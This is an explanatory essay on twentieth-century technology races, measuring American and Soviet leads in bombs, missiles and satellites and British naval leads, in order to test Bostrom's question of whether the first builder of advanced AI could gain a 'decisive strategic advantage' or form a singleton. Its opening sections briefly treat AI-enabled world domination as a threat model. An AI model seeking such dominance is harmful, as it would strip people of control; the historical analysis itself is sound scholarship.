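# Twentieth-century technology races and whether any lead proved decisive

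## What a race, a lead and a decisive advantage are

A technology race is a competition between states to build the first or best version of a particular machine or weapon. The great powers of the twentieth century raced to build bigger battleships, poison gas, radar, atomic and hydrogen bombs, long-range rockets and satellites, and later precision electronics and aircraft that radar can hardly detect. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used six of the nuclear and rocket races to judge how far ahead of its rivals the first builder of a very advanced artificial intelligence might be, and whether such a lead could give the builder control of the world. The historical part of that question can be studied separately. Some of these races produced leads of years. Did any of those leads prove decisive, and what did it decide?

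### Races

The older and narrower term is "arms race". The political scientist Samuel Huntington gave the classic definition in *Arms Races* (1958), where he called it "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or coalitions, growing out of conflicting aims or mutual fear. Each side has to be reacting to the other. Huntington did not count the American naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s as a race, because apparently no other power's shipbuilding had prompted it. The essay lists thirteen races that began between 1840 and 1946, twelve over ships, armies or aircraft and one over nuclear weapons.

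Huntington also distinguished quantitative races, in which each side builds more of the same weapon, from qualitative races, in which new weapons keep replacing old ones. A quantitative race is one long contest of unknown length, while a qualitative race is a series of short contests in which both sides start afresh with each new weapon. The races to the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and the long-range missile were qualitative, although both superpowers then built these weapons in large numbers.

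"Technology race" is the broader term, and it includes competitions for things other than weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a model of such races that draws on the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions look like threats to the other, and the patent race, in which nobody knows how hard the invention will be and the first to finish gains an advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why there is no GDP race. A first nuclear test or a first satellite in orbit is such a goal, but electronics has none because it is a general-purpose technology. Such a technology raises productivity across most of an economy, and historians can compare two countries' electronics only product by product.

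A race becomes strategically significant when it has real rivals, the winner gains something military or political, and each side believes that coming second is dangerous. The political gain can be mostly prestige. The first satellites were harmless, but launching one showed the world that a country had working rockets.

The belief does not have to be true. Huntington noted that in 1914 the German army thought the French had 121,000 more men than Germany, while the French thought the Germans had 134,000 more than France. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) gives two later cases. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared a German one, but Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, after hearing that a bomb would take three or four years. In the late 1950s American experts feared a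 "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, but a 1961 intelligence estimate found four Soviet intercontinental missiles against about forty American ones.

Huntington went too far in saying that the fear of a rival's sudden breakthrough had "virtually no basis in recent experience", since the American bomb was just such a breakthrough. He did allow for it as a rare exception, in which the United States had built the weapon for one conflict and carried it over into the next. A government that doesn't know how far its rival has progressed may also be right to hurry, even if it later turns out that the rival wasn't racing, as the Bulletin article acknowledges for 1942.

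### Leads, and how long they last

A side has a *lead* when it has a capability that its rival lacks or has only in a worse form. The *lag* is the time between the leader reaching a stated milestone and the next side reaching it. The milestone must be stated because the lag depends on which one is used. For example, a country may test its first bomb four years after its rival and need another ten to match the rival's stockpile. A lead is a *monopoly* while only one side has the weapon, and *superiority* when both have it but one side has more or better weapons.

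Huntington's figures for a naval race just before the period illustrate all four. France launched its first ironclad, a warship protected by iron armor, in November 1859. Britain launched its own in December 1860, so France had a monopoly of ironclads afloat for the thirteen months of the lag. French superiority, or at least parity, lasted longer. In May 1861 France had fifteen ironclads built or under construction and Britain seven. In February 1863 each navy had four ready for action, but the French ships carried 146 guns and the British 116. By 1866 Britain had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen, and heavier guns. For about five years France, the weaker naval power, had equaled or outclassed Britain in the ships that mattered most, but the two countries did not fight.

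The British caught up partly because they learned of the French building program within months and answered it with nine ships of their own. This is *diffusion*, the spread of a technology to others by spying, purchase, publication, copying or independent invention. A lead can also shrink when the rival finds a *countermeasure*, a device or tactic that reduces a weapon's effect without copying it, such as a gas mask against poison gas.

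Huntington concluded from cases like the ironclads that a state rarely loses a lead in numbers, which comes from effort and resources, but always loses a lead in quality, which comes from "discovery, luck, and circumstance". One reason is that separate teams working on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. The other is that modern weapons take years to go from design to production in quantity. During that time news of the work spreads, and the second power starts its own program before the first can profit from its lead.

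Huntington's 1958 claim that a lead "always" runs out is a strong one, and the long American leads in electronics and stealth aircraft are a harder test of it than any case available to him. The rule also leaves open what a leader can do before the lead runs out, which might be a lot even in four years.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls a large enough lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quoting *Superintelligence*, define as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Wealth, population, geography and allies therefore count as well as technology. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the state of everyone else. In *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo points out that a technology good enough to dominate the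 world of the year 1000 might not be good enough today. For example, a few regiments with machine guns might have dominated the world of 1000, but modern armies would defeat them.

The definition concerns what the holder *could* do, so a state might have a decisive strategic advantage and never use it. Some people think the United States was in roughly that position in the late 1940s, when it alone had atomic bombs.

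If the holder of a decisive advantage uses it, the result may be a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic with a great deal of internal variety would qualify. A technology race could lead to a singleton if an agency with a decisive lead used it to stop everyone else from catching up, especially in the technologies its own security depends on. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the change as one "from anarchy to hierarchy". In international relations, anarchy usually means a world with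 no authority above the states.

This is a very demanding standard, and most people who call a weapon decisive mean something much smaller.

### Three standards of decisiveness

The smallest claim is that a lead decided a war or a campaign. A larger claim is that it decided a rivalry between great powers, so that one of them gave up or could no longer compete. The largest, Bostrom's, is that it gave its holder world domination. In each case, a lead decided the outcome only if the outcome would probably have been different without it.

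Military theorists make similar distinctions within a single war. *Theory of Victory* (Bartholomees, 2008) separates tactical, operational and strategic success, which correspond roughly to the battle, the campaign and the political result, and argues that a crushing success in battle may decide nothing at the higher levels. It recounts how, after the Vietnam War, the American colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese officer that the United States had won all the battles. The officer replied that this might be true, but it was irrelevant. Verdicts can also change with time. The First World War looked like an Allied victory in 1918, but most people now see it as a military success that left the underlying political quarrels unsettled or made them worse.

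Gray (2002), in *Defining and Achieving Decisive Victory*, likewise separates operational, strategic and political decision, and proposes "strategic advantage" as a name for a result that falls short of decisive victory. Bostrom's similar phrase refers to a much larger advantage. Gray also warns that technology is no cure-all and that better armies tend to win. The side with the newest weapon often also has the better-trained army and the larger industry, so historians can easily credit the weapon with what the army and the factories did.

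A lead can meet the lowest standard, deciding a war, without deciding a rivalry or bringing world domination. In an invented case, Arland and Belmark are neighbors and old enemies. Arland builds a guided rocket that Belmark can neither match nor shoot down, and uses it to wreck Belmark's bridges and airfields. After ten weeks Belmark asks for peace and gives up a province. The two armies were evenly matched before the rocket, so the lead decides the war. But within four years a distant third power, Corvia, builds a similar rocket and sells it to Belmark, which rearms and demands its province back. The lead therefore does not decide the rivalry. Arland also never comes near world domination, because its rocket cannot reach Corvia and its army is too small to occupy even Belmark.

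### From a lead to lasting dominance

Arland's rocket worked perfectly well. What Arland lacked was everything that has to follow a working weapon. To turn a lead into dominance, a state has to:

1. produce the weapon in numbers large enough to matter;
2. deliver it to the targets that matter, which takes aircraft, ships or missiles with enough range, and often foreign bases;
3. use it, or threaten to use it, before rivals copy it or find a countermeasure;
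4. stop the defeated or frightened rivals from rebuilding, for as long as the dominance is supposed to last.

The leader's window opens when it has built and deployed a force big enough to win with, *P* months after its first working weapon. The rival gets its own first weapon *L* months after the leader does, then needs another *D* months to build a force just big enough to deter an attack. The window therefore lasts about *L* + *D* − *P* months. If *L* is 48, *D* is 12 and *P* is 36, it lasts two years. A good countermeasure can close it sooner.

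*D* is often much smaller than *P*, because a state may need far fewer weapons to deter an attacker than the attacker needs to conquer it. Leaks shorten *L*, which is Huntington's point about slow production. Huntington's example of a short window is the *Merrimac*, a Confederate ironclad of the American Civil War that "reigned supreme for a day" in March 1862, when it destroyed two wooden warships before meeting a Union ironclad the next morning.

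The fourth step is more political than technological. A leader can occupy its rival, inspect its factories, or threaten to bomb any new weapons plant, but it must be willing to keep doing so for decades. It may also consider *preventive war*, a war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Huntington recorded that a small but articulate group of Americans urged their government to wage such a war before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe of AI that the losers of a race may eventually catch up unless the leader has some way of holding them back.

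### Bombs, missiles and deterrence

Nuclear weapons dominate the argument about decisive leads, so their basic workings are worth having in mind.

A *fission bomb*, or atomic bomb, gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. If enough of the material is packed closely together, this chain reaction grows explosively within about a millionth of a second. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of enriched uranium into another, as in a gun. It held 64 kilograms of uranium and exploded with the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT, or 15 kilotons. The Nagasaki bomb used conventional explosives to squeeze a plutonium core of about 6 kilograms, and yielded about 21 kilotons. Making the enriched uranium or plutonium takes huge plants, and for most countries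 this has been the slow part of building a bomb.

A *fusion bomb*, also called a hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission bomb as its trigger. X-rays from the trigger fill the casing and compress a separate package of fuel, usually a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen, until hydrogen nuclei join and release far more energy. Yields can reach megatons, or millions of tons of TNT.

A *ballistic missile* is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then lets its warhead coast to the target along a high arc. An *intercontinental ballistic missile* (ICBM) carries a warhead between continents in about half an hour. A missile with *multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles* (MIRVs) carries several warheads and sends each to its own target. Missiles more or less solve the problem of delivering warheads, but they leave very little time to think. According to the Bulletin of the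 Atomic Scientists article, a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

*Nuclear deterrence* means persuading an enemy not to attack by making it expect unbearable retaliation. Military Strategy Magazine distinguishes it from coercion, or armed diplomacy, which uses force to intimidate, punish or deny. Deterrence works best when a state has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A *counterforce* attack targets the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. When both sides can retaliate, extra warheads add much less than they seem to. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that much of the American nuclear advantage disappeared from the early 1960s on, although the United States had just counted ten times as many ICBMs on its own side as on the Soviet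 side. Whether such a lead is worth anything in a war depends on how many of the other side's weapons would survive the first strike, and on how many surviving weapons the leading state is prepared to face.

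## How long the leads lasted in six nuclear and rocket races

The best-known attempt to measure twentieth-century leads in months is a table in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. It lists the years in which ten countries reached six milestones: the fission bomb, the fusion bomb, a satellite launch, a human spaceflight, the ICBM and the MIRV. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two to reach each one, and Bostrom estimated the gap between them. He did not give the exact dates he used, but the dates below give nearly the same gaps.

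| Race | United States | Soviet Union | Bostrom's gap (months) | Dates | Recomputed gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 | 16 July 1945 to 29 August 1949 | 49.4 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 | 1 November 1952 to 22 November 1955 | 36.7 |
| Satellite | 1958 | 1957 | 4 | 4 October 1957 to 31 January 1958 | 3.9 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 | 12 April to 5 May 1961 | 0.8 |
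| ICBM | 1959 | 1960 | 4 | 9 September 1959 to 20 January 1960 | 4.4 |
| MIRV | 1970 | 1975 | 60 | 19 August 1970 to some time in 1975 | 52 to 64 |

The Soviet Union led in satellites and human spaceflight, and the United States led in the other four races. The gaps Bostrom lists average just under 26 months, with a median of 20. He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically significant technologies, but he called the figures very approximate because the length of a gap depends on which capabilities are treated as equivalent.

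The first Soviet fission bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which spies had described in detail, so the two countries' first tests marked the same achievement. In the other races, the achievements being compared are less alike.

### Moving the finish line

The table gives 1953 for the Soviet fusion bomb, but its 36-month gap runs to November 1955. Bostrom explains in a note that the Soviet test of August 1953 involved fusion reactions, but the test of November 1955 was the first in which fusion supplied most of the power. The first American hydrogen device exploded on 1 November 1952, so the Soviet lag was about 9 months if the 1953 test counts and nearly 37 if it doesn't.

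The 9-month figure arguably understates the American lead. American physicists had already used an atomic bomb to set off a small fusion reaction in May 1951, so the lag is 27 months if any fusion counts. The order reverses if the measure is the first true hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft. The American device of 1952 used refrigerated liquid fuel and was far too big for an aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union dropped a true hydrogen bomb from a bomber in November 1955, six months before the United States first did so in a test, although the Americans had kept hydrogen bombs in stock since 1954.

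Bostrom's one-month lead for human spaceflight has a similar problem, because it compares an orbital flight with a suborbital one. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Alan Shepard's flight 23 days later lasted fifteen minutes and did not reach orbit. John Glenn became the first American in orbit on 20 February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

The ICBM is the hardest case because the winner depends on which milestone is chosen. The Soviet R-7 rocket first flew its full test range, from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, on 21 August 1957. The American Atlas did not make a comparable flight, of 6,350 miles, until November 1958, according to Hilltop Times (2009). By that measure the Soviet Union led by 15 months, but the R-7's dummy warhead broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The first fully successful R-7 flight with a prototype of the real warhead was in March 1958.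 Measured from that flight, the Soviet lead was 8 months.

Bostrom counts an ICBM only once it is deployed, which puts the United States first. *The 6555th*, a history of an Air Force missile unit, records that the Air Force accepted Atlas on 1 September 1959 and that its commander declared the missile operational about a week later. According to *Team V's ICBM systems celebrate 50th anniversary* (Bauer, 2009), a crew in California launched the first Atlas in its operational configuration on 9 September. The Soviet government formally took the R-7 into service on 20 January 1960, according to RussianSpaceWeb. Bostrom's four-month lead comes from these dates.

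Other deployment dates are just as defensible. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) reports that the first Atlas went on nuclear alert on 31 October 1959. Soviet builders completed the first operational R-7 pad, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, on 15 December, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Launch facilities for R-7-based rockets in Plesetsk*. By these dates, the United States led by six weeks. EUCOM, the American military's European command, says the R-7 became operational at Plesetsk on 9 February 1959, which would put the Soviet Union seven months ahead. That date is hard to accept, since the pad was not completed until ten months later.

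The United States put its first missiles with several separately aimed warheads (MIRVs), the Minuteman III, on alert in August 1970 and sent the first Poseidon submarine missiles on patrol in March 1971. The Soviet equivalents entered service in 1975, but Norris and Cochran warn that American government sources disagree on when Soviet missiles first became operational, so the exact length of the American lead is uncertain. The lead was longer for missiles with several warheads that could not be aimed separately. The United States had such a missile, the Polaris A-3, in September 1964, and the Soviet Union had one, a version of the SS-9, in about 1971.

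Three of the races have another plausible finish line, which would make the gap 9 months for the fusion bomb, 10 for human spaceflight and 15 for the ICBM. Using these gaps lowers the average across all six races only slightly, from 26 months to 24.5, but it lowers the median from 20 to 12.5 and changes the leader in ICBMs. Bostrom's broad range of months to years therefore holds up fairly well, but the individual gaps, except the fission bomb's, are not very reliable.

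### Sputnik

An R-7 rocket put Sputnik 1, the first satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, notes that the Soviet designers had replaced a much heavier satellite with a light, hastily assembled one because of the rocket's uneven test record. Sputnik 1 did little except broadcast a radio signal.

The United States had expected to launch the first satellite. It had announced its plans, chosen the Navy's Vanguard rocket, and ordered the Army to stop work on a competing project. Vanguard blew up on the launch pad on 6 December 1957. The Army had kept the ability to launch a satellite anyway, and its rocket put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958. The four-month lag behind the Soviet Union therefore came partly from a bad choice between two American rockets, and a better choice might have shortened or eliminated it.

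The American satellite was also much smaller. Explorer 1 weighed 31 pounds, while Sputnik 2, launched in November 1957, weighed 1,121 and carried a dog. Explorer 1 discovered the Van Allen radiation belts around the Earth, but this did little for American prestige. Eight of eleven Vanguard launches failed between December 1957 and September 1959, and television audiences saw the failures.

The military worry was more serious. A rocket that could lift half a ton into orbit could also carry a warhead to New York, and there was no defense against it.

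### The missile gap

Soviet boasts fed the American fear of a missile gap. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organized mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June treated the claim as fact, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA study of the episode.

American agencies then disagreed about how many missiles there would be. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a CIA memorandum of May 1961, lists the forecasts that the agencies had made a year earlier for Soviet ICBMs ready on their launchers:

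| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

In a National Intelligence Estimate that the U.S. State Department has published, analysts judged that a Soviet missile force as large as the Air Force forecast could give the Soviet Union high confidence, by about mid-1961, of severely damaging most American bomber bases in its first salvo. The United States still relied mainly on bombers to retaliate, so its second-strike capability seemed to be at risk. Bird and Bird point out that the Air Force, which made the highest forecast, also had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force. They add that little evidence supported any of the forecasts beyond a few test flights and rough guesses about factories.

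The analysts' basic difficulty was proving that missile bases did not exist. The U-2 spy plane could photograph a base if it flew over one, but its photographs could not rule out bases elsewhere in a country as large as the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower also suspended the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and his hopes for arms control. In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and flights over the country ended.

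The American Corona program solved the problem by sending cameras into orbit on satellites and recovering the film. Its first fully successful mission, in August 1960, was the fourteenth attempt, and it produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Lehman mentions that Eisenhower had hoped Sputnik would lead Moscow to accept satellites passing over its territory. The Soviet lead in satellites may therefore have helped make such overflights an established practice, and they revealed that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles.

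The estimates took another year to come down. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), dated 7 June, put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers, although analysts still could not confirm a single ICBM site beyond the test range. By September they thought this figure was "probably too high", according to a memorandum in U.S. State Department records, and estimates within the government ranged from "a few" to 125.

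*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, dated 21 September 1961, cut the US estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. It relied on good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBM bases were most likely. Analysts had identified three bases under construction and found that many suspected sites were empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, had also reported that spring that very few missiles were ready.

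The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and kept his figure of about 50 launchers. One of his reasons, included in the U.S. State Department's fuller text of the estimate, was that the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. This was a poor argument, since a government trying to hide its weakness might behave the same way.

Even the estimate of 10 to 25 was probably too high. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article's figure of four Soviet missiles matches the four R-7 pads at Plesetsk. There were two more pads at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan. A later American estimate, also among the State Department's papers, concluded that the Soviets had stopped deploying their first-generation missile at four launchers at one base.

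The Soviet Union had built so few because the R-7, though a good space rocket, was a bad weapon. It weighed 280 tons when fueled, needed huge launch pads with their own railway lines, and used liquid oxygen, which boils away and can't be stored in the tanks. FAS's *R-7* puts the normal time to prepare one for launch at about ten hours. American analysts later inferred that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and press on with a smaller missile. The Space Review's *Unleashing hell* calls that successor, the R-16, the first practical Soviet ICBM.

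Later counts of ICBM launchers, at the end of each year, give a gap in the opposite direction from the one Americans had feared:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 12 | 4 |
| 1961 | 57 | 10 |
| 1962 | 203 | 30 |
| 1963 | 597 | 80 |
| 1964 | 907 | 180 |
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 |

The Soviet figures are still uncertain, with American intelligence estimating 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964, including some at the test range, but the pattern is clear enough. The United States passed 100 launchers in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1964, a lag of about two years, compared with the four months Bostrom gives for the first deployed missile. The American lead in numbers ended in about 1969. By then American analysts were making the opposite mistake, and their forecasts in the 1960s generally underestimated the Soviet build-up, according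 to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

The Soviet Union did have many shorter-range missiles. The September 1961 estimate was 250 to 300 launchers for missiles with ranges of 700 or 1,100 nautical miles. Most were within reach of NATO targets in Europe, so the shortage of Soviet ICBMs offered West Germans little reassurance.

The window formula above, *L* + *D* − *P*, shows why a 15-month lead in test flights gave the Soviet Union so little. *L*, the lag between the two countries' first full-range flights, was 15 months. The United States then needed about 11 more months to put one Atlas on alert, so *D* was about 11 even if we ignore its 1,600 bombers. The Soviet Union needed 28 months from its first flight to its first operational pad, and far longer for a force that could win a war, so *P* was at least 28. The window was therefore at most about minus two months, which means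 it never opened.

### The Moon, and what the leads bought

Gagarin's flight revived the impression of Soviet superiority, and President Kennedy responded by publicly committing to land men on the Moon. Lehman calls the resulting Apollo program a "counter-Sputnik". Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969. Luna 15, an unmanned Soviet probe, crashed on the Moon while the American spacecraft was still there, and the Soviet Union never landed a person there.

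The early Soviet leads in space brought the Soviet Union prestige and some diplomatic gains. Ghana and several other countries strengthened their ties with Moscow, and left-wing parties in the West cited Sputnik as proof that central planning worked. Lehman suggests the success may have made the Soviet government bolder in Berlin and Cuba. This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the other causes of those crises.

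Sputnik also provoked a very large American response. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the research agency now known as DARPA, and had begun paying to train many more scientists and engineers. The Navy took an attack submarine already under construction, cut it in two, and inserted a section with sixteen missile tubes. This put the first Polaris missile submarine on patrol in 1960 instead of about 1965. The American nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967, although it had already been growing quickly before Sputnik. The Soviet Union may have lost more from its lead than it gained, at least in military terms.

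Lehman goes further and argues that the American response eventually hastened the internal collapse of the Soviet Union. If so, Sputnik helped decide the rivalry against the Soviet Union. This argument links one satellite to the collapse through a long chain of causes, and it would need much more evidence about the Soviet economy.

The American lead in deployed ICBMs was useful because it let the United States expose Khrushchev's false claims about Soviet missile strength. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced in a speech that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. Khrushchev could no longer gain leverage by claiming missiles he didn't have. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead, known as the missile gap, had also been a major issue in the 1960 presidential election and may have contributed to Kennedy's narrow win.

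Of the other leads, the fission bomb had the quickest effect, since the United States used it on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. The lead in fusion bombs provided a few years of much more powerful weapons, which neither side used in war. The lead in MIRVs gave the United States more warheads. Its strategic total roughly doubled from about 5,200 in 1970 to about 10,100 in 1975, while the Soviet total rose from about 2,200 to 3,200. When the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs in large numbers, Americans began to feel vulnerable in turn. That fear contributed to the large American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

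### How big a gap luck can produce

Even equally capable rivals rarely finish at the same moment. In a note, Bostrom suggests treating the lag between them as the result of random draws from a normal distribution, or bell curve.

If the projects' finishing times are independent and normally distributed, with the same average and the same standard deviation *s*, about two thirds of the projects will finish within *s* of the average. The difference between two projects' finishing times is then also normal, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*√2. The average size of that difference, ignoring who won, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, which is 2*s*/√π, or about 1.13*s*. A longer calculation gives an average gap between first and second of 0.85*s* for three projects and 0.54*s* for ten.

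If *s* is 24 months, the expected leads are:

| Rivals | Expected gap between first and second |
|---|---|
| 2 | 27 months |
| 3 | 20 months |
| 10 | 13 months |
| 100 | 9 months |

Bostrom points out that the gap shrinks slowly as rivals join. He also doubts that a race would have very many competitors, since usually only a handful seriously pursue any one technological goal.

With two rivals, Bostrom's average gap of 26 months implies an *s* of about 23 months. That is close to the example's value, but the match is a weak test because some value of *s* will fit any average. The spread of the gaps is more informative. With *s* at 24 months, a gap between two rivals should be under six months only 14 percent of the time, yet three of Bostrom's six are. Three or more such gaps in six races would happen about 4 percent of the time. If the other finish lines are used for fusion, human spaceflight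 and the ICBM, only the satellite gap is under six months, which is not unusual. Six races are too few to settle whether the spread fits.

The assumptions are also wrong. The projects affected one another. Bostrom himself notes that the side behind often gained from spying and published information, and that seeing an invention work encourages others to try, all of which shortens lags. The six races were not independent either, because the R-7 served as the Soviet ICBM and also launched Sputnik and Gagarin. A delay in that rocket would have shifted three of the Soviet dates.

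Rivals also start at different times and with different priorities. If one side finishes two years later than the other on average, and *s* is still 24 months, the expected gap rises from 27 months to about 34. The increase is much less than two years because the slower side sometimes wins.

### Races that the table leaves out

Bostrom chose technologies that the superpowers regarded as important for military or symbolic reasons. All six have a visible milestone, such as an explosion or a launch, which makes them easy to date but also unusual. He left out radar because exact gaps in months are hard to find, although at least two countries were using it within a couple of years of its introduction. He says much the same of large software projects, which arrive in installments and are difficult to compare.

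Some leads were secret. The United States recovered film from a spy satellite in August 1960, and the Soviet Union first did so in April 1962. That 20-month lead mattered more to the missile gap than Sputnik's four-month lead, but the public knew nothing of either spy satellite. British government cryptographers also kept a lead secret. They had known the two main methods of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages, since the early 1970s. Academic researchers discovered these methods in 1976 and 1978.

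The length of the leads also depends on the choice of two superpowers, which had the money and the motive to follow each other closely. By Bostrom's dates, Britain was the third country to build a fission bomb, seven years after the United States, and France was the third to launch a satellite, eight years after the Soviet Union. China became the third to launch a person in 2003, 42 years after the Soviet Union. A leader that faced only one of these slower rivals would have had a much longer lead.

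Finally, the table includes only races that both superpowers finished. It omits the Moon landing because the Soviet Union gave up. No other country had landed anyone there by the end of 2000, and by then the American lead was 377 months. Adding it to Bostrom's six would raise the average lead from 26 months to 76, and the median from 20 to 36.

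## Battleships, tanks and aircraft carriers: inventing first, building more and using better

The Soviet Union got little from flying the first ICBM. Earlier in the century, Britain had built the first modern battleship, the first tank to fight in a war and the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, but it kept its lead only in battleships. Germany made better use of tanks in 1940, and the United States and Japan overtook Britain in carriers.

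### HMS Dreadnought

A typical battleship of 1905 had four heavy guns, usually with a 12-inch bore, and a mixture of smaller ones. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where the shells splashed, and at long range they couldn't easily tell which guns had made which splash. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in December 1906, had ten 12-inch guns and otherwise only light guns to use against torpedo boats, so one set of corrections served all ten. It was also the first battleship with steam turbines, in which steam spins a rotor instead of pushing pistons. They gave it a speed of 21 knots, about three more than older battleships.

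Other navies had the idea of an all-big-gun battleship at about the same time. The United States completed its first two in 1910. Japan's *Satsuma* had mixed guns only because 12-inch guns were scarce, according to *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*. Many historians now think Admiral Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, was trying to get ahead of the American and Japanese navies and to save money, more than to answer Germany (Skold, 2023, *The Race with No Finish Line*).

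The new ship made every older battleship second-rate, and Britain had more of those than anyone else. Nathaniel Barnaby, the navy's chief designer in the 1880s, had resisted Fisher's taste for novelty for this reason. Fisher thought a fresh start would hurt Britain's rivals more. British shipyards could replace old ships faster than anyone else's, and a sudden jump in design would make the ships that rivals had just begun obsolete. He called this "plunging", as the historian Matthew Seligmann recounts in a chapter of *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, 2016).

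Germany's first answer was the *Nassau*, and the lag again depends on the milestone. By the dates in Hansard (1912), the record of the British Parliament, the *Nassau* was started 22 months after the *Dreadnought* and launched 25 months after it. The *Nassau* began its official trials in October 1909, 34 months after the *Dreadnought* had finished its own. Hansard elsewhere gives May 1910 as the end of the *Nassau*'s trials, which makes the lag 41 months from the end of one ship's trials to the end of the other's.

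The table counts dreadnoughts, the new type of battleship, together with battlecruisers, which had similar guns but were faster and usually had thinner armor. The German figures include ships that had started trials but not finished them.

| End of year | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 |
| 1908 | 3 | 0 |
| 1909 | 7 | 2 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 |
| 1911 | 14 | 9 |
| 1912 | 22 | 13 |
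| 1913 | 27 | 17 |
| August 1914 | 29 | 17 |

Some published totals are higher because they include unfinished ships. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship* counts 34 British and 24 German ships completed or nearing completion in 1914. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, includes all ships under construction and gets 45 and 26.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German program, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which he thought would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. By the end of 1911 Germany had 64 percent as many of the new ships as Britain, so Fisher's fresh start had given it an opening, but by August 1914 the figure had fallen to 59 percent. Britain also still had about forty older battleships in 1914 and Germany about twenty-two, a ratio of 55 percent. Britain had therefore lost very little of its superiority through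 Fisher's gamble.

### Shipyards and money

The new ships cost both sides more than their predecessors. The *Dreadnought* cost £1.78 million, 16 percent more than a battleship of the previous year's program, and the *Queen Elizabeth*, launched eight years later, cost £3.01 million by Seligmann's figures. Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4* puts the *Queen Elizabeth* at £4 million. Skold cites an estimate that moving to the new type added £181,000 to the price of a British battleship and about £350,000 to a German one.

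Seligmann contrasts a 105 percent rise in the German naval budget between 1905 and 1914 with a 32 percent rise in the British one over roughly the same years. The percentages exaggerate the difference because Germany started from a much smaller budget. Both annual budgets grew by about £12 million over the period. The British percentage also depends on the starting date, since the Churchill Archives Centre's figures show British spending rising by 69 percent between 1907–08 and 1913–14.

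The more important difference was that Britain could afford to build more. Germany was also paying for one of the largest armies in Europe, and its government struggled to raise taxes. Britain's "People's Budget" of 1909 brought in new taxes that paid for warships as well as social programs. That year the British feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its construction. The fear was exaggerated, much like the later missile gap, but Britain responded by starting eight dreadnoughts and battlecruisers between June 1909 and January 1910, while the German navy law allowed for four a year.

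British yards were also faster. They built the *Dreadnought* in 14 months, but that was a special effort. The next ten British battleships took 24 to 29 months each, compared with 33 for the German *Nassau*. These dates come from Hansard, and the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, warned that they might not be comparable.

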